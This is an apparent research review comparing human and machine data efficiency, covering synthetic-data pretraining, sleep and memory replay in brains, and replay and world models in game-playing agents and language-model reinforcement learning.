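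The rewriting model was Meta's Llama 3.1, which had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Some of the saving may therefore come from knowledge Llama gained from that text, and a comparison with people should count it. The researchers think their method would also work with a generator trained only on the small collection, given enough computation, but they didn't test this because a model trained on so little text couldn't follow instructions.

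*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) suggests that generating training text takes a smaller share of the total computation as models grow. The share was 27 per cent for a model with 400 million parameters and 19 per cent for one with 1.1 billion. The larger model scored 4.1 percentage points higher than one trained only on repeats of the original text. It was still 3.7 points ahead after fine-tuning, so later training doesn't necessarily erase gains from better pretraining.

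### Whether the savings multiply

The savings are hard to combine because researchers measured them against different starting points.

| Method | Data saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 3.7-fold | One pass |
| Five-model ensemble (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 3.75-fold | Tuned repetition |
| 960 passes (Mandal and colleagues) | 12.9-fold | Standard Slowrun baseline |
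| Grid patterns (Lee and colleagues) | 1.4- to 1.6-fold | No practice beforehand |
| Related documents (Yang and colleagues) | About 4-fold, by the formula | Repetition |
| Generated explanations (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 1.8-fold | Tuned repetition |

The 12.9-fold saving already includes the gains from repetition and ensembling, so multiplying it by the figures in the first two rows would count those gains twice. Some of the other gains seem to combine. Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that rewriting documents and adding explanations still helped when they used an ensemble. Generating text with a model and training an identical model on it didn't help an ensemble further, perhaps because that procedure already works much like an ensemble.

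If the gains from grid patterns, generated explanations and the 960-pass method multiplied fully, they would cut the data needed about 37-fold. Nobody has tried all three together. AI companies already use some of these methods. For example, the K2 Team's corpus includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The remaining reduction for their models is therefore probably smaller.

It is also uncertain whether the savings last at larger scale. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and got similar savings each time. They expect the savings to continue because the error falls at nearly the same rate with all their recipes. But the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on over 9,000 times as much text as their largest collection. Q Labs says how its methods behave at larger scale is an open question.

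The computation required may be prohibitive at first. If training with a tenth of the data takes 100 times as much computation at every scale, matching Grok 4 with a tenth of its text would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3 per cent. At that rate, computation would increase a hundredfold in a little over three years. A tenfold saving in text would be valuable to companies that have run out of it, even if it does little to match the brain.

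For the typical person in the word count, a 12.9-fold saving would reduce the gap with the largest K2-Horizon model from 54,000-fold to about 4,000-fold, and the hypothetical 37-fold saving would reduce it to about 1,500-fold. So known methods of replacing data with computation explain or close only a small part of the gap. Prior knowledge, better examples or a different learning method would have to account for the rest.

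These experiments don't rule out a much larger effect of size, because their ratios of parameters to data were far below a brain's. Kim and colleagues' largest single model had seven parameters for each token of text, and the models in Q Labs' March ensemble had 180 combined. By Knoche's count of 150 trillion synapses, a brain has about 500,000 synapses for each token of language it encounters by age 18. Gwern expects very large networks to behave differently at such ratios, but experiments this small wouldn't show whether they do.

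Byrnes has a more basic objection. He agrees that extra passes help when engineers are short of text, but he thinks they are largely irrelevant to a comparison with people. Someone who is going over yesterday's events is mostly not paying attention to anything new, so Byrnes counts time spent on old experience too. If every pass is counted, the 960-pass models processed 96 billion tokens, over 300 times what a typical person hears and reads by age 18. His objection is weaker for sleep, when the brain takes in very little anyway, so going over old experience displaces almost nothing.

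## What sleep and replay do for learning in brains

People spend about a third of their lives asleep. If the brain uses that time to replay the day's events, it learns from each experience more than once, and counting only the words and sights a person takes in underestimates the brain's training. The best-known account of how this might work is *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995).

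### A fast learner and a slow one

The theory began with people who had brain damage. In 1953 a surgeon treated a man's epilepsy by removing much of his hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain. Afterwards the patient, known as H.M., could form almost no new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but he remembered older events and was as intelligent as before. People with such damage can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure they see in a mirror, and can slowly learn facts through frequent repetition.

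McClelland and colleagues concluded that mammals have two learning systems. The hippocampus changes its connections a great deal after an event happens once or a few times. The cortex changes only slightly each time, so it needs many exposures, which the hippocampus provides by replaying the event.

One example is someone who watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon on television at a grandfather's 70th birthday party. The sights and sounds produce activity across much of the cortex. Nerve fibres carry a compressed version of this activity to the hippocampus, where a small set of cells fires together and the connections among them strengthen. Those cells represent this combination of the astronaut, his words and the party. The connections in the cortex change too, but not enough to hold the memory by themselves.

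A week later, somebody mentions the birthday. That fragment activates some of the same cells in the hippocampus, and their connections activate the rest. Fibres running back to the cortex then recreate much of its original activity, and the person remembers what Armstrong said. This replay can also happen without a reminder, in idle moments or during sleep, and each time the connections in the cortex change a little more. Eventually the cortex can produce "one small step" without the hippocampus. The parts of the memory that recur in most replays last best, so a person may remember the sentence for life and forget where they heard it.

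Experiments on animals support the idea that memories move in this way. Kim and Fanselow (1992) gave rats shocks in a chamber and later damaged the hippocampus. Rats operated on within a day showed no fear of the chamber, while those operated on weeks later were still afraid. Waiting longer couldn't have left the rats with a better memory if the brain had made two copies at the start and both had only faded. In severe human cases, hippocampal damage disrupts memories from the previous 15 years or more, so the move can be very slow.

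### Why the cortex can't learn everything at once

McClelland and colleagues used artificial neural networks to explain why it would be a bad idea for the cortex to store events directly, even though the brain could then avoid this slow procedure.

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on pairs of words, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", and then on a second list that gave the same first words new partners, such as "banana" for "locomotive". People can still recall more than half of the first list after learning the second. The network lost practically all of the first list before it got any of the second right. This was one of the earliest demonstrations of catastrophic forgetting.

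McClelland and colleagues showed how a neural network can learn new facts without overwriting old ones. Their network already knew about plants and animals, and they taught it that penguins are birds that swim but can't fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as flightless swimmers. When they mixed the penguin facts with the earlier material, it learned more slowly but kept nearly everything it had known.

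Slow, mixed training also helped the network find structure. It first learned to tell plants from animals, then trees from flowers and birds from fish. When the researchers then taught it only that a sparrow is a bird, again mixed with the old material, it correctly answered other questions about sparrows. So learning slowly at the start can make later learning more data-efficient, because the network can infer many other facts from one new fact.

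In the simulation, the researchers could show the network all its old training data again, an advantage that brains may not have. The hippocampus can replay the new example, the penguin, but the theory also requires a source of old examples. Everyday life provides some of them, and the cortex may reactivate others. How well this protects old knowledge in people is mostly inferred from simulated networks.

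### Replay in sleeping rats

In 1994, Matthew Wilson and McNaughton looked for replay directly by recording 50 to 100 cells at once in the hippocampus of rats before, during and after they explored an enclosure. Many hippocampal cells are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Cells that represented overlapping places fired together as the rat moved around. They tended to fire together again afterwards, while the rat rested or slept somewhere else, but they hadn't done so during sleep before the exploration. The effect appeared in sharp waves, bursts of activity that last about a tenth of a second.

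The recordings showed that patterns from waking life return in sleep, but not that the rats learned anything from them. Girardeau and colleagues (2009) tested that by interrupting ripples, the very fast oscillations that accompany sharp waves. Their rats had to remember which three arms of an eight-armed maze contained food. For an hour after each day's training, a computer detected ripples as they began and cut them short with an electrical pulse. Other rats received the same kind of pulse just after their ripples, which left the ripples intact. The rats with interrupted ripples did worse in the maze.

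This is good evidence that something in ripples helps rats remember places. But the pulses removed whole ripples, so the experiment doesn't establish that the replayed content was what mattered. The theory also requires replay in the hippocampus to reach the cortex, and in 1995 McClelland and colleagues had little direct evidence that it did. Ji and Wilson (2007) later found matching replay in the hippocampus and visual cortex of sleeping rats. However, Dragoi and Tonegawa (2011) reported that some sequences of cells that fired as mice ran along a new track had already occurred while the mice rested, before they had seen the track. Some apparent replay may therefore reflect patterns the brain already had.

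### How much a night's sleep helps people

Experiments on people usually compare what two groups remember after one has slept and the other has stayed awake. Researchers express the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. A difference of 0.28 means that the average sleeper outscores about 61 per cent of the people who stayed awake, compared with 50 per cent if sleep made no difference.

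*The sleep benefit in episodic memory*, a doctoral thesis by Berres, includes a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of many studies) that compares memory after sleep with memory after an equally long time awake. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, by Newbury, Crowley and colleagues (2021), combines studies in which people lost a whole night's sleep before or after learning. Crowley, Alderman and colleagues did the same for nights with only 3 to 6.5 hours of sleep. Journals tend to publish positive results, so the table also gives estimates adjusted for missing studies.

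| Comparison | Source | Difference in memory (standard deviations) | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or waking after learning | Berres | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Normal or no sleep after learning | Newbury and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Normal or no sleep before learning | Newbury and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Normal or short sleep | Crowley and colleagues | 0.29 | No bias detected |

Sleep seems to help memory, but the benefit is modest and the individual studies are weak. Newbury and colleagues calculate that the average study of sleep loss after learning had a 14 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they found, while researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. Studies with the fullest descriptions of which participants were excluded showed no clear effect.

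Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023) ran one of the stronger experiments, reported in *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*. They fixed their plan before collecting data and tested 488 people, far more than usual. Participants studied 20 short lists of related words. Some recalled them about 12 hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake. Others recalled them immediately, in the morning or the evening, to check for effects of the time of day. Those who slept remembered more of the words than those who stayed awake.

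It is harder to say why sleep helps memory. Replay might strengthen memories, but sleep also keeps new experiences from interfering with them. Ellenbogen and colleagues (2006) tried to separate these explanations by teaching some people a competing list shortly before the test. If sleep only shields memories, the people in this group who had slept should have lost their advantage. Instead, they did better than those who had stayed awake by about three standard deviations, a very large effect for this field. *The role of sleep for memory consolidation* (2023) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with more people, and calls the research up to then inconclusive.

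Quiet rest while awake may also help. *Should we all just take 10?* (Parra, Zhang and Radvansky, 2026) combined 51 studies comparing brief rest after learning with a demanding task. Rest helped patients with memory problems more than healthy people, and older adults more than younger ones. Many studies of healthy young adults found no benefit. Any benefit could come from replay, since sharp waves also occur in rats that are awake and still, or from less interference. Berres concludes that the benefit of sleep probably has several causes, including active replay, less interference and consolidation that happens whenever the brain isn't taking in something new.

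Newbury and colleagues report two results that replay explains less well. Losing a night's sleep after learning harmed memory for practised skills about twice as much as memory for facts and events, although the hippocampus matters most for those. The harm was 0.41 standard deviations when people took the test straight after the sleepless night, but 0.18 when they had slept again first. The difference might arise because the hippocampus holds a memory until the next chance to consolidate it, or because the people without recovery sleep were tired during the test.

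Researchers have also looked for signs of consolidation in the sleeping brain's electrical activity. *Bayesian meta-analysis reveals the mechanistic role of slow oscillation-spindle coupling* (Ng, Noh and Spencer, 2025) found that better memory correlates with how short bursts called spindles line up with the slow waves of deep sleep. Attempts to improve memory by strengthening slow waves have been less encouraging. *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep* (Harlow, Jané and colleagues, 2023) combined studies that played bursts of noise to sleepers for this purpose. The estimated benefit was 0.99 standard deviations for 2013, but it shrank steadily with each year of new studies up to 2021.

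### Sleep and the discovery of a hidden rule

People can remember a word list better without learning more from it. An experiment by Wagner and colleagues (2004) is the best-known evidence that sleep can help people discover something new.

*Insights into sleep's role for insight* reviews studies in which participants had to reduce a string of eight digits, each a 1, a 4 or a 9, to one final answer. If the first two digits were the same, participants wrote down that digit, and if not, they wrote down the third possible digit. They then compared their answer with the next digit in the same way, and so on to the end of the string. For example, the string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4 gives the answers 1 9 1 4 4 1 9. Participants were not told that the last three answers always mirror the three before them. The second answer is therefore also the final one, so anyone who notices the pattern can stop after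 two steps.

People practised briefly, then either slept or stayed awake for eight hours before trying again. Of the 22 who slept, 13 found the shortcut, compared with 5 of 22 who stayed awake overnight and 5 of 22 who stayed awake during the day. Sleep didn't help people who hadn't practised first, so being well rested doesn't explain the result.

With groups this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain. In *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* (2023), 4 of the 22 people who slept in silence found the rule and nobody who stayed awake did. Sleepers did better, as in 2004, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and far fewer of them found the rule than in the earlier study. *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (2021) suggests a different explanation. In that study, 83 per cent of people who only reached the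 lightest stage of sleep during a short break found the rule, compared with 30 per cent of those who stayed awake. The advantage vanished in people who went on to deeper sleep, when replay should be most common.

The evidence that sleep preserves what people have learned is stronger than the evidence that it helps them extract the gist. Someone who studies "nurse", "hospital" and "sick" will often wrongly remember "doctor", which links them. *Sleep smart*, a review of sleep and learning, describes experiments in which people made this mistake more often after sleeping, and interprets it as a sign that sleep had extracted the lists' general meaning. Mak and colleagues at first found the same in their experiment with 488 people. After a reader spotted an error in their statistical model, Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2026) published a correction in November. The sleepers still remembered more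 of the words they had studied, but the increase in false memories was no longer statistically significant.

### Sleep as the price of learning

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli's rival explanation, the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, is that learning while awake strengthens synapses overall. Stronger synapses use more energy and take up more space. They also make nerve cells less selective, because a cell with many strong inputs fires in response to a wider range of signals. They propose that sleep corrects these problems by weakening synapses across the brain.

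Sleep could improve memory by weakening synapses, if it weakens the less useful ones more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the synapses for a useful pattern have a strength of 15 at bedtime and the others a strength of 10. If sleep cuts both by a fifth, to 12 and 8, it saves energy, but the useful synapses are still only 1.5 times as strong as the rest. If the useful synapses fall to 12 but the others fall to 4, the ratio rises to 3, and the pattern stands out better even though no synapse has grown stronger. Tononi and Cirelli think sleep is selective in this way. In their account, the sleeping brain reactivates old and new memories, and the synapses that take part most strongly and consistently keep more of their strength.

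In 2017, their group used electron microscopes to measure nearly 7,000 synapses in the cortex of mice. The area where two cells meet at a synapse was on average about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after waking, though the largest synapses hardly differed. This method requires dead tissue, so the researchers compared different mice and couldn't watch a synapse shrink. They also inferred a synapse's strength from its size. Sleep can also build connections. Yang and colleagues (2014) trained mice to run on a rotating rod and found that sleep afterwards helped nerve cells grow new spines, the small bumps that receive signals, on particular branches. Mice that the researchers kept awake grew fewer.

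Both theories include the reactivation of memories, so evidence of replay doesn't favor either one. McClelland and colleagues propose that replay gradually writes a memory into the cortex, which should strengthen the relevant connections there. Tononi and Cirelli propose that replay marks which connections to spare while the rest weaken. Both effects could also occur together in different synapses.

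Memory tests don't distinguish well between the theories. Tononi and Cirelli's hypothesis implies that people who have missed a night's sleep should find it hard to learn anything new, because their synapses are already too strong. Newbury and colleagues found that losing sleep before learning does more harm than losing it afterwards, but this could also be because tired people pay less attention. A better test might look at the details of a memory, such as the voice that read out a word. Those details should fade if sleep prunes weak connections, but survive if it replays whole events. Mak and colleagues say it is still unclear which happens, and that finding out would take more than a behavioural experiment.

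### Dreams and overfitting

Gwern points out that the shrinking of synapses during sleep resembles weight decay, which discourages memorising in artificial networks. He thinks the brain has to sleep to shrink all its synapses at once because they are in use during the day. He also thinks dreams aren't essential but may make learning somewhat more data-efficient, because they are a more extreme kind of replay than is possible while awake.

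Erik Hoel's overfitted-brain hypothesis (2021) gives dreams a much larger role. An animal's days are repetitive, so its brain risks overfitting to them. Engineers often prevent overfitting in a network by adding noise to its training data or hiding parts of it, and Hoel suggests that dreams do the same for brains. This would explain why dreams are so strange. A dream in which a person's office is also a ship is a poor way to rehearse the day, but it might stop the brain from relying on irrelevant details.

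Hoel's idea therefore conflicts with the view that dreams help by faithfully repeating events. It predicts that people who lose dreams should still do well at exactly what they practised but worse at variations on it, and that repetitive tasks should trigger dreams about them. Stickgold and colleagues (2000) found something similar when people played the video game Tetris for hours over several days. Many saw falling blocks as they fell asleep, including three of five people with amnesia who couldn't remember having played. But this doesn't show that the images improved anyone's play.

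A direct test is difficult because researchers can't remove dreams without changing sleep. The most vivid dreams occur in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, and some antidepressants suppress nearly all REM sleep for months without obvious harm to memory. This is evidence against any theory that REM sleep is essential for learning. It is weaker evidence against Hoel's theory, because dreams also occur in other stages of sleep and doctors rarely test how well their patients generalise.

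### Whether consolidation saves data

If replay works as McClelland and colleagues believe, people need less data because the cortex can learn a little from one event many times, much as a model can be trained on the same text several times. H.M.'s case shows that losing most of the hippocampus makes it very hard to learn facts from a few exposures. This shows the value of a fast, lasting memory, which language models lack, but gives little evidence of how much sleep adds to it.

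Nobody has measured how much data sleep saves a learner. A researcher could do so by finding how much extra study people who stayed awake need to match those who slept. The two groups differ by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, so one more look at the word list might be enough. Such a small benefit seems unlikely to explain much of a 100,000-fold gap. But a person sleeps about 6,500 nights by age 18, and the effects may build up. Most experiments cover a single night and test recall of particular items, so they would miss a slow improvement in how the cortex organises knowledge.

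If consolidation mainly protects old knowledge, it saves data by sparing people from relearning what they knew each time they learn something new. That would help with continual learning more than with a child's first language. If sleep mainly repairs the side effects of learning, it explains even less of the human advantage, because weight decay already does a similar job in artificial networks without an offline phase.

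People who grow up with a damaged hippocampus are the hardest cases for the claim that replay explains why humans learn so efficiently. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) described three young people with such damage, one injured at birth, one at four and one at nine. They couldn't reliably remember what had happened that day, yet they attended ordinary schools, and their language, reading and factual knowledge were average or slightly below. So children can learn a great deal without a healthy hippocampus to replay their experiences. However, the damage was mostly confined to the hippocampus, and the regions around it could have compensated, since McClelland and colleagues had suggested that these regions might learn at an intermediate speed.

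Consolidation can also be much faster than the original theory implied if the learner already knows something relevant. Tse and colleagues (2007) spent weeks teaching rats where in an arena to find food of different flavours. The rats could then learn the places of two new flavours in a single trial. When the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new places, but when they did so three hours after learning, the rats did not. The memory had become independent of the hippocampus within two days, and this fast consolidation depended on what the rats had already learned about the arena.

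## Whether replay and imagined experience close the gap in machines

Engineers have used replay in artificial learners since the early 1990s. Newer systems also practise on imagined events generated by a learned world model. In some video games, these methods have cut the amount of real experience a machine needs by a factor of several hundred.

### Why new training erases old skills

*Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks* (Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a tiny network to show what causes catastrophic forgetting. The network had to distinguish four black-and-white images of 100 pixels each, and it was trained on two of them before the other two. When the images had fewer than 12 pixels in common, the network learned all four. With more overlap, it lost the first two as it learned the others, because it came to associate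 the shared pixels so strongly with the later images that it misidentified the early ones.

In a large network, nearly every parameter contributes to many skills, so training on one batch of examples can damage skills that the batch doesn't test. The training calculation doesn't measure that damage.

*Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* lists three standard remedies: mixing old examples with new ones, training a network to recreate old examples, and freezing the connections that matter most to old skills. Mixing requires keeping the old data, and freezing leaves less room for new learning. Recreating examples avoids both problems, but van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, found that the basic version worked well on toy problems and was hard to scale.

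### Replaying stored games

A game-playing agent has a particularly bad case of this problem, because each moment of play is almost identical to the one before. If it spends ten minutes in one room, it trains on nothing but that room. DeepMind's DQN, which learned 49 Atari games in 2015, avoided this by storing its latest million moments of play and training on random samples of them. It learned to satisfy this equation:

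Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the future reward predicted for taking action a in situation s. The immediate reward is r, the situation that follows is s′, and "max" selects the best action in s′. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. After each sample, the training program adjusts the left side of the equation to bring it closer to the right side.

DQN made one training update for every four moves, using 32 stored moments each time, so it trained on each moment about eight times. When DeepMind removed replay in a test on the game Breakout, the score fell from 317 to 10. Even with replay, DQN needed about 38 days of play per game.

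Later agents reuse each moment far more often. An agent called BBF (2023) performs best with eight updates per move, which uses each moment about 256 times at the same batch size. That much repetition encourages overfitting, so BBF shrinks its parameters as it trains and periodically resets part of the network.

### Planning with a learned model of the game

Replay can improve an agent's judgement of what it did, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A world model can, and *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that uses one both to choose its moves and to learn more from stored play.

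The agent first uses one network to convert the screen into a compact set of numbers called a state. A second network takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates how much reward will eventually follow from a state.

Before each move, the agent tries several actions in its model and follows their predicted consequences. It drops the least promising and looks further ahead with the rest. After it plays the best move it found in the real game, the training program corrects the model's prediction errors. The program also uses the search result as a training target for the network that suggests actions, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

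The agent uses its model to re-evaluate old experience too. A stored game records the rewards that an earlier, less skilled version of the agent went on to collect, and these may badly understate what the current version could achieve from the same position. So the agent imagines playing on from there in several ways and averages the results:

value of a position = average over imagined paths of [discounted rewards along the path + estimated value of where it ends]

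An inaccurate model would make this estimate worse, so early in training, and for recent play at any stage, EfficientZero V2 relies on the rewards it actually received.

### What two hours of Atari teaches

The usual test of this approach is Atari 100k, which gives an agent 100,000 moves, or about two hours, in each of 26 games. Researchers put the games on a common scale:

normalised score = (agent's score − score from random play) ÷ (human score − score from random play)

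Random play therefore scores 0 and the human player scores 1. The human player was a professional tester who had practised each game for about two hours, so the comparison matches playing time but not prior knowledge.

EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. Wang and colleagues call this superhuman, but the agent beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix account for about half the total used to compute the mean. The table gives the agent's raw scores on some of its best and worst games, alongside the scores of MeanQ-BBF, which Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) introduced in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*.

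| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 (2024) | MeanQ-BBF (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2 | 31 | 400 | 187 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 16,930 |
| Pong | −21 | 15 | 21 | 17 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 | 1,205 |
| Hero | 1,027 | 30,826 | 9,705 | 4,950 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 1,524 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30 | 0 | 23 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 60 |

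The agents do well in games where rewards come often and fast reactions are enough, but fail where a player has to explore a large area or do many things correctly before scoring. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic before the player scores. In Private Eye, the player gathers clues across many scenes, and most agents never get past the small reward in the first scene.

A basic limit on imagined practice is that a world model learns from what the agent has seen. If the agent has never reached a reward, the model has no data from which to predict one. A person who sees a chicken beside a road in a game, by contrast, guesses from the start that the goal is to cross it.

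### Whether later agents explore better

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on Atari 100k. MeanQ-BBF, which has no world model, averages the estimates of five copies of BBF. Feigenbaum and colleagues found that this raised the mean of the middle half of scores from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. Making a single network five times larger took 14 times as much computation and lowered the score to 0.72. The ensemble beat people on 10 games, though the researchers used a lower replay rate than works best for BBF.

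*Optimistic World Models* (2026) altered DreamerV3, another world-model agent, so that its imagined futures were biased towards good outcomes, which encourages it to explore. The agent's average score on Atari 100k rose from 97 to 153 per cent of the human level. On Private Eye, the altered version scored nearly twice as much as the original, but this took 40 million samples of play, at least 100 times the two-hour limit in Atari 100k.

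*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports larger gains on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture, three games so hard to explore that Atari 100k leaves them out. The system searches for places where its predictions are uncertain and trains a player only after it has found a high-scoring route. It needed about a tenth as much play as agents trained with rewards for novelty. However, its training method can restart the game from late in a successful run, which a person at an arcade machine can't do.

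Prior knowledge helps with a different part of the problem, which is working out what to do. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on hard games without any practice. In Freeway, it immediately identified the need to move up the road and scored 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, it identified the need for the key but couldn't control the character well enough to reach it, and scored 0. In Private Eye, it scored −1,000. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models are much better at working out unfamiliar games, although those games are turn-based.

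A machine can also skip exploration if someone gives it the rules. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), a programming agent read a game's source code and wrote a strategy from it. Rare rewards then mattered much less. Few situations outside games and software come with source code, so the result is weak evidence about learning from experience.

### Finding diamonds from recorded play

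Minecraft is a much bigger world than any Atari game. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make progressively better tools and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

DreamerV3 was the first agent to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every copy of the agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at the game's usual 20 steps a second. The agent had simplified controls.

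Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, then built Dreamer 4, which never touched the game while it was learning. It had only 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, with their key presses and mouse movements. Training had three phases:

1. The network learned to predict the next frame of video from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The researchers added outputs that imitated the players and predicted the rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool.
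3. Starting from recorded moments, the agent acted while the world model generated what happened next. The training program made actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. It also penalised the agent for straying too far from human play.

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 real games, each an hour long. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of games and an iron one in 29 per cent. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, a model with far more general pretraining, imitated the same players and made the iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. So Dreamer 4 benefited from practising in its world model, from learning to predict the video, or from both. Hafner and colleagues found that the imagined practice helped most with the hardest steps.

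They also point out that Dreamer 4 used a hundredth of the data of VPT, an OpenAI agent trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, and did far better. But a simple imitator trained only on the paid players' recordings also beat VPT. Software had estimated the actions in the YouTube videos, whereas the recordings contained the real ones, so Dreamer 4 needed less data partly because its data was better.

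Dreamer 4 also had help that a beginner wouldn't have. A fixed list of prompts set its next task, so it didn't have to work out that diamonds require an iron pickaxe. And 2,541 hours is more than five months of play at 16 hours a day, surely far more than most people need to find their first diamond.

The result most relevant to data efficiency may be that the world model needed few labelled actions. Trained on all the video but with action labels for only 100 hours of it, the model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as it did with every label. It could also predict them in two regions of the game where it had never seen a labelled action. This supports LeCun's case for learning about the world mostly from video.

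### World models that work only with constant correction

An agent can play well even if its world model is poor. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five well-known agents, froze each one's world model, and then trained a new player entirely inside it.

| Agent | Original player | New player trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
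| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the models' imagined games, the ball sometimes vanished or changed direction for no reason. The researchers repeated the test with four of the agents on all 26 Atari games. The new players did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 games, depending on the agent. The researchers trained each agent only once, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance.

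Lu and colleagues suggest that the models mainly supply extra variations on recent play. During training, new real games keep correcting the model, so it has to be accurate only about situations the agent currently encounters. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training. Two agents got worse, as expected, but Simulus didn't, so the explanation is incomplete.

Dreamer 4's world model was also frozen during the last phase of training, and the agent still improved. The model was about ten times larger than the largest one in the Pong study and learned from over a thousand times as much play as an Atari 100k agent gets, and training kept the agent close to human behaviour. Any of these could explain why the results differed. Still, an agent can't safely replace a few hours of real experience with unlimited imagined experience unless its model is accurate, and making the model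 accurate takes data.

### Giving networks a sleep phase

Tadros and colleagues tried something closer to biological sleep. They trained a network on ten kinds of image, two at a time, and after each round gave it random noise that preserved only the average brightness of each pixel across all the images it had seen. During this noise phase, a connection strengthened if the cells at both ends were active one after the other, and weakened if the receiving cell was active while the sending cell was inactive.

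The table gives the percentage of test images the network classified correctly at the end. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of image only | 19 | 19 |
| With a sleep phase after each round | 48 | 45 |
| With 0.75 per cent of old images mixed in | 80 | 39 |
| With both | 86 | 58 |
| All ten kinds at once | 98 | 72 |

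Without sleep, the network remembered little except the last two kinds of image. The noise contained no pictures of the other kinds, so the knowledge that sleep recovered must still have been in the connections, even though the network could no longer use it. In the four-image network, the recovery came from weakening the connections that linked early images to later answers, which resembles Tononi and Cirelli's idea that sleep prunes connections.

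*Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* found a similar benefit in a simulation closer to real nerve cells. After the network learned a new task, its performance on an old one fell to 52 per cent, about what guessing would give. Alternating the new training with sleep prevented this. Sorrenti and colleagues (2024) gave an image classifier separate phases modelled on deep sleep and dreaming, and found that the dreaming phase helped it learn later tasks.

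These experiments used small networks and simple images, and most of the recovery was partial. On MNIST, a sleep phase helped much less than storing less than 1% of the old images. That supports Gwern's claim that deep learning has no equivalent of sleep and no apparent need for one, because ordinary training on mixed batches is enough even for continual learning and replay. A developer can also copy a network and train the copy while the original keeps working, so a machine doesn't have to stop to consolidate what it has learned. But adding sleep to the stored images raised the score on both tests, so sleep provided some benefit that mixed batches didn't.

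### Why language models rarely reuse their attempts

Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model on each of its attempts once, then discards the attempt. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that this is simple and avoids training the model on behaviour it no longer produces.

The standard correction for old attempts is to weight each one by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it:

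weight = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

This weighting can go badly wrong for long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 per cent more likely, the whole answer has become about 21,000 times more likely (1.01^1000), and that one stored answer could outweigh the rest of the batch. Practical methods limit the weights or apply them token by token, but learning is still often unstable, according to the survey.

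In 2026, several groups found ways to reuse attempts anyway. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, discard stored attempts after a set number of training steps and always mix the rest with fresh ones. They favour attempts that scored much better or worse than others at the same task, because the model can learn the most from these. This method beat ordinary GRPO on five mathematics tests with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act over many steps, gradually lowering the priority of each stored episode as it ages.

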